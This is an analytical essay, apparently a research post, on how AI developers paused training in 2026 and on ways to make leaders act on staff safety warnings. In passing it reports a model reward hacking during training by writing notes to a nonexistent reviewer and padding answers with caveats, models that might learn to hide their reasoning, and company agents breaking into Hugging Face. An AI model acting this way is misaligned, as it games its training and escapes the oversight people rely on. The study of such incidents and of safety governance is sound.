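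In February, Anthropic was training its Mythos Preview model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many caveats. These were signs of reward hacking, or earning rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

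By spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It found problems with more than 10% of the tasks and fixed those before putting them back.

That same month, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work.

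Anthropic's security effort is probably the clearest example of a developer heeding its staff. The security team saw a danger, and the company made a real sacrifice before an accident forced it to. But Anthropic doesn't say whether any executive resisted at first, so it's unclear from this case how its leaders treat warnings they dislike.

Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the later incidents. The reviewers had no obvious stake in the tasks they approved, and may simply have had too many warnings to check.

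### The training pauses of summer 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company did smaller-scale training and tests.

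OpenAI's reasons were the intrusion and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. After determining on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The company said the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

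The announcement doesn't mention a staff warning. The evidence about Astra presumably came from OpenAI's own testers, so in a broad sense staff delivered bad news and executives acted on it. The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Months earlier, it had prioritized its schedule over two employees' warning about monitoring, but it made a large sacrifice once the danger was public and hard to dispute.

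An actual break-in is much stronger evidence than an employee's worry, so a fair-minded executive would respond to it more strongly. This difference therefore doesn't prove that the executives were biased against the employees' warning.

OpenAI also faced outside pressure from members of Congress, who were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Staff had some leverage too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had recently left and quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, who argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

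Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, as well as outside hacking tests of those models. Some of these pauses were probably under way when it made the earlier statement. The two statements are compatible, since the company never stopped training altogether, but the first would have given outsiders little idea of what the company was doing.

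### The petition and the executives who signed it

In late July, staff at several AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. It warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to slow AI development.

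Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the petition, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI group. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

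The petition was easy for executives to support because it didn't require them to do anything, such as delay a model, and no company would lose ground to the others if they all slowed down together. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes the criticism that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The signatories' answer, given in the petition, is that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

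Altman had said by 30 July that the intrusion had forced OpenAI to pause training. Some people in the industry credited the petition with the summer's training pauses, but it was at most an additional reason for OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended. He says no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

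Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse-detection software, which it had found inadequate for more capable models. It had limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei calling these delays costly. Anthropic's decision about release was similar to those at Google and OpenAI discussed earlier, but Anthropic waited and they did not.

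Amodei had already come to believe that the industry should slow down. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two things had convinced him over the previous few months: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. There is no sign that his staff had to overrule or outlast him.

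It is hard to say what Amodei lost by delaying. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had raised $81bn in its stock market debut 11 days before the announcement. Its shares then rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Rumours of a codebreaking discovery at the company had circulated that weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise. Amodei also could not have known, when he decided to wait, how investors would react.

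If he expected praise, though, the delay is weaker evidence of how seriously he took the danger. In the opening worked example, backing down cost the leader $10m personally. If it instead gained him $10m in reputation, his cost of delay would fall from $30m to $10m. Even a leader who halved the tester's estimate of the risk would then wait, because the delay would still seem worth $12.5m. A leader can therefore make the right decision while discounting the warning, and might not make it again if he expected no praise.

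The delay may also do little to slow AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If Anthropic keeps this up, the group expects full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later.

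Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But these forecasts estimate only the length of a delay. Six weeks of security work could make a model much harder to steal even if the next dangerous capability arrives on nearly the same date.

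Outsiders can't easily check that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. An internal schedule from before the decision would help settle this if it showed that the company had planned to start in November.

### What staff said in the autumn

Staff were still worried after the summer's pauses. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Amodei's first essay appeared within days, though nothing published links it to the resignation.

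The colleague's agreement suggests that people at Anthropic could voice this fear openly, so the mum effect probably doesn't explain whatever the company failed to do. The quoted remark is about building AI in general, so it can't show whether executives ignored a warning about a particular model.

On 24 November, six days before Amodei announced the delay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Several employees of frontier developers felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profits first.

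OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson cited the pretraining delay, so the company had decided on it before the article was published. Staff may have pressed for the delay in private, but neither company said so in its reply.

Mills doesn't say how many of her sources worked at each company. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. A six-week delay might satisfy the first group but convince the second that executives were out of touch.

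### How the stops compare with the ignored warnings

| Stop in 2026 | Known cost | Outside event | Rule set in advance | Leader's known view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Three days of training | None reported | None reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic, April | Month-long freeze, about 150 engineers moved | None reported | Conditions for returning to normal work | Not reported |
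| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of some training, largest run on hold | Hugging Face intrusion | Partly, the Critical threshold | Altman favoured pacing |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks of riskier training | Its own models' incidents | None reported | Amodei had signed the petition |
| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei | No, it adopted a higher standard | Amodei favoured slowing down |

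Robbie Miller at Uber and David Lochridge at OceanGate asked leaders to do something they had not already decided to do. None of the stops in the table is known to have begun with such a request. OpenAI's shelved erotica mode is a better example of staff helping to change a leader's plan, though others also objected.

Only OpenAI's pause owed much to a threshold set in advance, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained that threshold. The company said it wanted broader safeguards, which may well make the framework stricter. Still, a rule constrains leaders less if they can change it when following it becomes difficult. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

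Stopping was also easier for OpenAI when it first withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, and for Google when it kept Meena from the public in 2020, because neither faced a rival like ChatGPT. By late 2026 a delay could do a company far more harm, so Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence that a leader with a large stake can wait. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and losing six weeks does less harm to a company in the lead.

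A case in which staff want to stop, but the chief executive disagrees and a rival is about to launch, would reveal more. Such disputes may already have happened without becoming public. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to what its employees have. If that access extended to internal debates about safety, the evaluators could record each warning and the leaders' response before anyone knew who was right.

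## Tests of ways to make leaders stop failing projects

Most of the leaders who slowed AI development in 2026 already wanted to. Researchers have studied what changes the mind of someone who would rather continue by giving many people the same failing project and varying the conditions under which they decide. None of these experiments involved the head of an AI company or a warning about harm to outsiders, so any lessons for frontier developers are inferences.

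### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a project must pause or end. A firm can agree on one before anyone has lost money or has to explain a failure.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested two kinds of rule on senior executives, who had to decide whether to withdraw a new product after a poor launch. A ready-made rule reduced the executives' commitment much more than rules they wrote for themselves at the time of the launch, which had little effect.

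Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) report in *Stuck in the Past* that between 45% and 100% of the executives kept the product, depending on the condition, while all 20 academic experts who saw the same financial figures would have dropped it. Some executives ignored the rule they had written.

A developer's safety framework resembles these self-imposed rules because the company writes it and can change it, as OpenAI was doing in the summer of 2026. On this evidence, a framework would restrain a leader more if someone else set its thresholds.

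A rule also has to use the right measure. OpenAI's flattering update did well in the company's pre-launch tests, and no rule covered the testers' unease. Results close to a threshold are another weak point. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 51%. A leader who wants to release it can ask for a second run or question whether two of the tasks were fair, and both requests may be reasonable. Unless the rule also specifies who settles such disputes, the leader still does.

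### A new decision maker

Giving the decision to somebody new removes the need to defend an earlier choice. In the 1997 experiments, this worked slightly better than the ready-made rule, which was the next best of the five aids tested. Giving executives better information did little, and none of the five aids removed the bias completely. A 2002 study of commercial lending, which Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite, likewise found that changing the decision maker reduced escalation but didn't end it.

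Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, used a simpler task to test people who take over a failed goal. Some students set a goal for what share of the letter "a"s in a text they could circle in one minute. Others received the same goals from the experimenters, and a third group was told they were replacing someone who had set such a goal and missed it. Students then divided two more minutes between the old goal and a new one. Those who had set the failed goal spent 71% of that time on it, compared with 60% for those who had been given it and 51% for those who had inherited it. Only the difference between those who had set the goal and those who had inherited it was statistically clear.

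The students who inherited a goal split their time almost evenly, as people with no preference might. But unlike the others, they hadn't already spent a minute on the task, so freedom from blame wasn't the only difference between the groups. Progress from the first minute also counted towards the old goal, so continuing with it wasn't obviously a mistake.

Two experiments by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) more directly tested the effect of changing who is responsible, with less encouraging results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's 1976 experiment, lists their outcome as mixed. In the first experiment, the researchers found no evidence that the effect was stable over time, so the benefit to a company of bringing in a new decision maker may fade.

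### Why a successor may carry on

Biyalogorsky and colleagues tested whether people escalate only if they made the first decision. They gave 142 business students and middle managers a scenario in which a company could spend $2.5m on machinery for an improved truck valve. Some made the launch decision and were told that success would probably put them on a fast track to senior management. Others gave their boss an anonymous opinion and then, in the scenario, spent two years on a different project. Everyone later learned that the valve's market share was disappointing because of a production fault that nobody could fix. Selling the machinery would now bring in more than continuing.

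Of the 130 people who had favoured the launch, or whose forecasts implied that they would have, 68 wanted to keep the valve. Those with higher initial hopes rated its market share and the growth of the market more favourably than the new figures justified. People also tended to give less importance to whatever had disappointed them. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in how they revised their beliefs, so people who had only liked the idea seem to have interpreted the bad news much as those who had launched the valve did. The later experiments on preferences by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues agree with this.

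The researchers concluded that involvement in the first decision was not a major cause of escalation, but their figures are less decisive. Involvement multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 before the researchers adjusted for people's beliefs about the valve, and by about 2.2 afterwards. The second estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance, but it was almost the same as the first. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people's beliefs affect whether they continue, but much weaker evidence that responsibility has no effect.

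A successor may also feel a need to justify the predecessor's choice. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, told 55 students about an earlier participant whose chosen division had done badly. Students who had imagined his thoughts and feelings gave that division more money than students who had tried to stay objective. In a second experiment, with 54 students, those who had taken a manager's perspective gave bigger pay rises and more holiday to a poor performer the manager had hired.

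The third experiment used 33 economics students, who should have known that past spending is irrelevant. Half first wrote about working with other people and half about working alone. Those who wrote about teamwork invested more in a stranger's failed choice and felt worse about themselves after seeing it fail. The effects in the three experiments ranged from 0.58 to 0.96 standard deviations, larger than the 0.41 effect of responsibility in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues. But small studies often overestimate effects, so the true ones may be smaller.

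A co-founder or deputy who takes over a release decision at an AI company may want to protect a friend as well as a favourite project. An outsider would be a better choice, but would know less about the model and might stop a sound project by mistake.

It may sometimes be better to keep the original decision maker. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, presented projects from the start as real options, which a firm can continue or drop after a key event. People who saw projects described this way treated bad news about the event as more negative and more important, and they escalated less. A developer could copy this by telling investors that a training run buys the option to release a model, and that release will depend on the results of safety tests. This would take little effort, but researchers don't seem to have tried it on leaders who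 have spent years on a project.

### Blame and accountability

If people escalate to defend their reputations, making failure less threatening should reduce escalation. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared this with other remedies in a laboratory experiment in 1992. Commitment fell when people set minimum targets in advance, when failure threatened them less, and when they expected to be judged on how they had made the decision. It tended to rise when they expected to be judged on the results.

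An earlier test at a company had suggested that reassurance could backfire. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) gave 123 employees of an international engineering firm a story about a sale that a competitor would probably win. In the story, the firm had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had set aside to pursue the sale. Employees could stop there or risk the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Continuing meant an expected loss of $80,000, compared with a certain loss of $60,000 from stopping.

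The researchers told some employees that they themselves had approved the spending and others that a predecessor had. They also described the approval as either good or poor judgement. The table shows how many employees chose to continue.

| Who approved the spending | Described as good judgement | Described as poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

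People told that their own judgement had been good were more than twice as likely to continue as those told it had been poor. They also saw less risk in spending the rest, so the reassurance seems to have made them more hopeful as well as less ashamed. Responsibility for the spending made little difference overall. Half of those who had supposedly approved it continued, compared with 45% of the others.

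The safer lesson from this experiment is that a board can promise a chief executive they won't be fired for stopping a project, without also telling them the project was a good idea. The experiment doesn't show that companies should blame their leaders, because the employees only imagined having approved the spending. Blame can also teach staff to hide bad news.

The promising result on accountability has not replicated. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* describes a 2021 replication in which researchers copied the materials and procedure of the 1992 experiment as closely as possible and found no effect. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, and again found no effect.

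*Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* suggests one reason such accountability might not always help. Early in a project, a person who must show that they followed a careful process may gather more information, and gathering it often requires the project to continue. *Decision making and accountability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that a process can also become a box-ticking exercise.

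Holding people accountable for results may work better than the early experiments suggested, since most of those experiments lasted a single session. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports on a forecasting tournament that ran for many months, in which people held accountable for their accuracy did better than people held accountable for their methods. But forecasters get regular feedback, while the head of an AI company can't wait for a catastrophe to learn whether a release was reckless, so a board would have to judge most safety decisions by how the leader made them.

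### Dissenters, committees and consultants

An easier remedy is to leave the decision with the leader but make sure they hear the case for stopping. Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest asking decision makers to write down how they might be wrong. They admit that this may not change a belief that didn't come from analysis, and a founder's conviction that a technology will change the world could be such a belief.

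A firm can also appoint a devil's advocate. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested this method against genuine disagreement with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. Groups searched for information in a less one-sided way when a member really preferred another option than when a member was assigned to play the critic. In related experiments, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that an assigned critic could lead people to think of more arguments for their original view.

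These researchers didn't measure whether groups stopped failing projects, but their results suggest that an exit champion who really doubts the project would be more effective. If a chief executive asks a loyal colleague who has no real doubts about a release to argue against it, the chief executive could leave the meeting more confident than before.

Committees don't reliably prevent escalation. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, reviews earlier research, including a simulation with 66 teams in which shared hope increased escalation more than fear reduced it. In other experiments it reviews, entrepreneurs were more likely to persist with losing projects when their teams recommended it. A release committee of people who helped build the model might therefore strengthen the leader's belief in it.

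Outside consultants have no earlier decision to defend, but Kadous and Sedor argued in 2004 that their usefulness also depends on why they are reading about the project. A consultant who studies the files for another purpose may form a picture of the project that leaves out the case for stopping. A developer could therefore get poor advice if it hires an evaluator to help improve a model and only later asks whether to release it. It would be better to ask for a recommendation on release from the start.

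### Troubled projects that changed course

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey interviewed 42 auditors in the late 1990s about software projects that had stopped or recovered. No single factor always turned a project around. In most cases, senior managers, internal auditors or outside consultants pushed for the change. Auditors may remember their own profession's role as larger than it was, and the study had no comparison group of projects in which similar people had pushed for change and failed.

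The best-known case is Denver's new airport, where the city planned an automated system of small rail cars to carry baggage. At a demonstration for the press in 1994, the system damaged bags and scattered their contents. The airport had been due to open in October 1993, and each day of delay was costing about $1m. The mayor, Wellington Webb, hired a German consultancy, Logplan, to examine the system. After its report, he announced that the city would build a conventional backup with tugs and carts for about $50m. The airport opened in February 1995 with a much smaller automated system.

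Ramiro Montealegre and Keil divided Denver's change of course into four stages: the city recognised the problem, re-examined its plan, looked for an alternative and then carried out its exit. The alternative helped Webb back down because he could still open an airport. A developer's leader may also find it easier to postpone a model if the company can offer something else, such as a restricted release.

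Every extra day spent on Denver's automated baggage system delayed the airport's opening, so time pressure gave leaders a reason to abandon the system. This is unusual, and at an AI developer time pressure usually pushes leaders toward release.

Outside scrutiny also preceded the cancellation of California's child support system project. According to *Cutting Your Losses* in MIT Sloan Management Review, a state assembly committee asked in an April 1997 report how bad a project had to become before the state's technology chief would consider ending it. He cancelled the child support project seven months later. The trouble was obvious by then, so the report may only have hastened the decision.

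### Independent authority at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and managers had not pursued engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and decide on any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

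An authority of this kind does more than advise, because a project manager who wants an exception has to persuade someone who gains nothing from an early launch. NASA set one up, then reorganised it within about two years and gave more of the work back to engineering managers at its centres.

NASA's arrangements did not prevent its administrator from overruling safety objections. In June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They had recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery returned safely in July.

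One safe flight is little evidence of whether Griffin was right, but he heard the objection from people whose job was to raise it, and he overruled them openly. Lochridge had no such standing at OceanGate. But nobody can calculate how many accidents NASA's independent engineers have prevented, because NASA has had few crewed flights and there is no comparison group.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

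Any employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a differing professional opinion, a written objection to one of the agency's technical positions. A panel of people not involved in the matter reviews the objection, and the employee can usually propose candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Staff can also use a simpler procedure to refuse to endorse a document the agency is still preparing.

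The procedure gives an objection formal status and requires someone to answer it, which several of the Dutch auditors could not achieve. It does not force the agency to change its position. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the senior inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, argued that the plant should close until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal. Experts had considered his argument and may have been right to reject it.

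Evidence on whether staff trust the procedure is mixed. Employees file only a handful of formal opinions a year, which could mean either that most disputes end earlier or that people are afraid to file. A 2018 internal study reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed they had suffered for it. In 2016, seven of the agency's engineers petitioned it as private citizens to correct a weakness in nuclear plants' electrical systems, using a channel meant mainly for the public. Their choice of that channel probably means the agency's internal ones need improvement.

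The commission also differs from an AI developer in that it doesn't own the plants it regulates. This makes dissent easier, because an employee who objects to a plant's licence isn't threatening the agency's income.

### How the remedies compare

In nearly all the experiments, stopping the project was the correct answer, so a remedy would look successful even if it made people more cautious about everything. Stefan Schulz-Hardt raised this objection to all previous studies in *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, a research plan published by the DFG, Germany's main research funder. Suppose 60 of 100 troubled projects will fail and 40 would recover. A remedy that made leaders stop all 100 would look successful in an experiment that included only the 60, even though it would also end the other 40.

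| | Failing projects stopped (of 60) | Sound projects stopped (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20 | 5 |
| Remedy that improves judgement | 40 | 5 |
| Remedy that only adds caution | 40 | 20 |

The two remedies would get the same score in an experiment that used only failing projects. For a firm with ordinary products, the second could do more harm than good. Extra caution is easier to defend in safety decisions, where an accident may be far worse than a needless delay. But leaders will have good reason to object if several safe models are delayed for months.

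The next table ranks the remedies by strength of evidence and shows how each would affect the opening worked example. In that example, a leader delays only if p × s × H exceeds D + K. Here p is the reduction in the probability of harm from delaying, H is the harm, s is the leader's share of that harm, D is the loss from delay, and K is the leader's personal loss from backing down.

| Remedy, best supported first | Evidence | What it changes |
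|---|---|---|
| New decision maker | Reduced escalation among executives and in lending, but later results are mixed | Removes K, and corrects p if the person had no earlier hopes |
| Stopping rule set by somebody else | Worked about as well with the same executives | Replaces the leader's estimate of p with a test, and makes continuing costly |
| Describing the project as a real option | Several experiments by one team | Raises the leader's estimate of p after bad news |
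| Genuine dissent | Better than assigned dissent, but measured by how groups searched for information | May correct p |
| Outside review | Interviews and cases, with no comparison group | May correct p |
| Independent authority | NASA's experience | Gives the decision to someone with a different s, D and K |
| Formal procedure for dissent | The nuclear regulator's experience, with doubts about trust | Brings the staff's estimate of p to senior managers |
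| Accountability for process | One positive experiment and a failed replication | Meant to correct p |
| Making failure less threatening | Contradictory results | Lowers K, but may also lower the leader's estimate of p |

The top two remedies could easily be ranked in the opposite order. Researchers have tested new decision makers more often, but in doing so they have also found more ways for that remedy to fail. A company could combine the two remedies by having an outsider apply a rule that the leader did not write.

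Independent authority ranks low because there is little evidence for it, but it has the largest effect in the worked example. Someone who counts the whole harm and loses nothing by backing down would delay the release even after discounting the warning by half, because delay would still bring a benefit of $25m at a cost of $20m, whereas the leader with the same doubts released the model. An independent authority can therefore make the right decision despite a fairly large error of judgement, provided that the leader can't overrule it.

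## Who can overrule the leader of an AI developer

Few people at an AI developer have authority that the leader can't override. Four questions help to judge a body meant to check the chief executive.

- Is it independent, or can the leader choose, pay or dismiss its members?
- Do warnings from staff reach it without passing through the leader?
- Can it stop a training run or a release?
- Can it use that power and survive?

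Legal documents can largely answer the first three questions, but answering the last usually takes a real dispute, like the one OpenAI had in November 2023.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman and removed Greg Brockman from the board. Within five days they agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four left the board.

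The best evidence on what the directors knew comes from one of them, Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. He testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the three independent directors, or one of them, asked him for evidence after he told them of his concerns. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he felt Altman "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

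The warning therefore reached the independent directors without going through the leader, but much of it came through Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who supplied most or all of the screenshots. Sutskever believed what she told him, and it didn't occur to him to check it with the other people involved. He recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing the witnesses his memo named.

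The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about another executive's opinion on the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had thought he knew at the time.

Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, testified in 2026 that Altman's dismissal had no single cause, and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever told the same court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the next board attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. Because the dismissal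 was not a response to a warning about one dangerous model, the dispute is better evidence about the power of boards than about escalation.

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly to Altman. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, but nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed, and signed the letter asking for Altman back.

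The directors had no alternative ready, unlike Denver's mayor, who had a conventional baggage system to fall back on. They spent part of the weekend discussing a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever hated the idea, and practical obstacles soon ended it.

Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. A more careful board might have interviewed the witnesses, lined up a successor and explained its decision to the staff, but even that might not have been enough. Many employees owned equity in OpenAI, so they shared some of the leader's interest in carrying on. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could make the company worthless by leaving.

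### OpenAI's safety bodies since then

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, under a structure that dates from October 2025. Its Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's safety framework would allow the release. OpenAI accepted those terms in an agreement with California's attorney general. When the arrangement began, all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

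OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power than the board. Its members are employees who review a model's test results and safeguards and make a recommendation to the company's leaders. Under the 2025 version of the safety framework, the leaders could reject that recommendation, and the board could reverse their decision.

Formally, the committee has the independence and power that safety staff lack, but it is less clear what the committee is told. The two employees who warned about poor monitoring in 2026 wrote to executives, and nobody has said whether the committee saw their emails. Some safety staff did have contact with directors. Korbak and colleagues write that Mikita Balesni discussed an industry commitment on monitoring with board members as well as senior executives. But they sent their own letter to the committee after OpenAI had dismissed them.

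The committee is not publicly known to have blocked anything Altman wanted. If it did, employees might threaten to resign, as they did when the board fired him in 2023. A specific test result would strengthen the committee's position by giving safety researchers a reason to take its side.

OpenAI has moved the first decision on urgent problems further down the company. It expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity after the most serious monitoring alerts. These teams can act much faster than a committee, but they all work for the chief executive.

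### The Preparedness team

Directors who don't work at the company need staff to tell them how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's Preparedness team did much of that work, assessing whether models could cause a catastrophe and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

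An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The disagreement is about whether what remains is still a team. Nobody disputes the new division of work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Preparedness team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

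CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said more advanced technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development. The company also called the change streamlining. At the time, it was preparing to go public and Altman was telling staff to focus on the core business.

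There is a good case for what Brockman described, because engineers may dismiss a central safety team's reports as paperwork, whereas a specialist who works beside them can catch a problem earlier. OpenAI could also still act on a dangerous result after the change. In August it slowed its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking ability, although some of the testing may have come before the change.

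Specialists in separate teams may each see only part of a problem, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Jain is now the obvious person to combine what they see, and it matters a lot whether she can take a worrying conclusion to the Safety and Security Committee if Altman or Brockman disagrees with it.

OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. It had earlier broken up the team that Jan Leike co-led and another on readiness for artificial general intelligence. Each change may have had a sensible reason, but a team that management can reorganise at any time can't be independent of management, however good its people are.

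### Evaluators with the access of an employee

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to give outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, ongoing access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already taken a similar step. Unlike the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, an embedded evaluator could follow a dispute between testers and executives as it happened, and would not need the chief executive to pass on a warning.

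Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI in their letter to keep the promise. OpenAI replied in October that it was still committed to bringing evaluators in, according to NPR. That wording suggests the full access had not yet begun, and the company's public statements do not show whether it has begun since.

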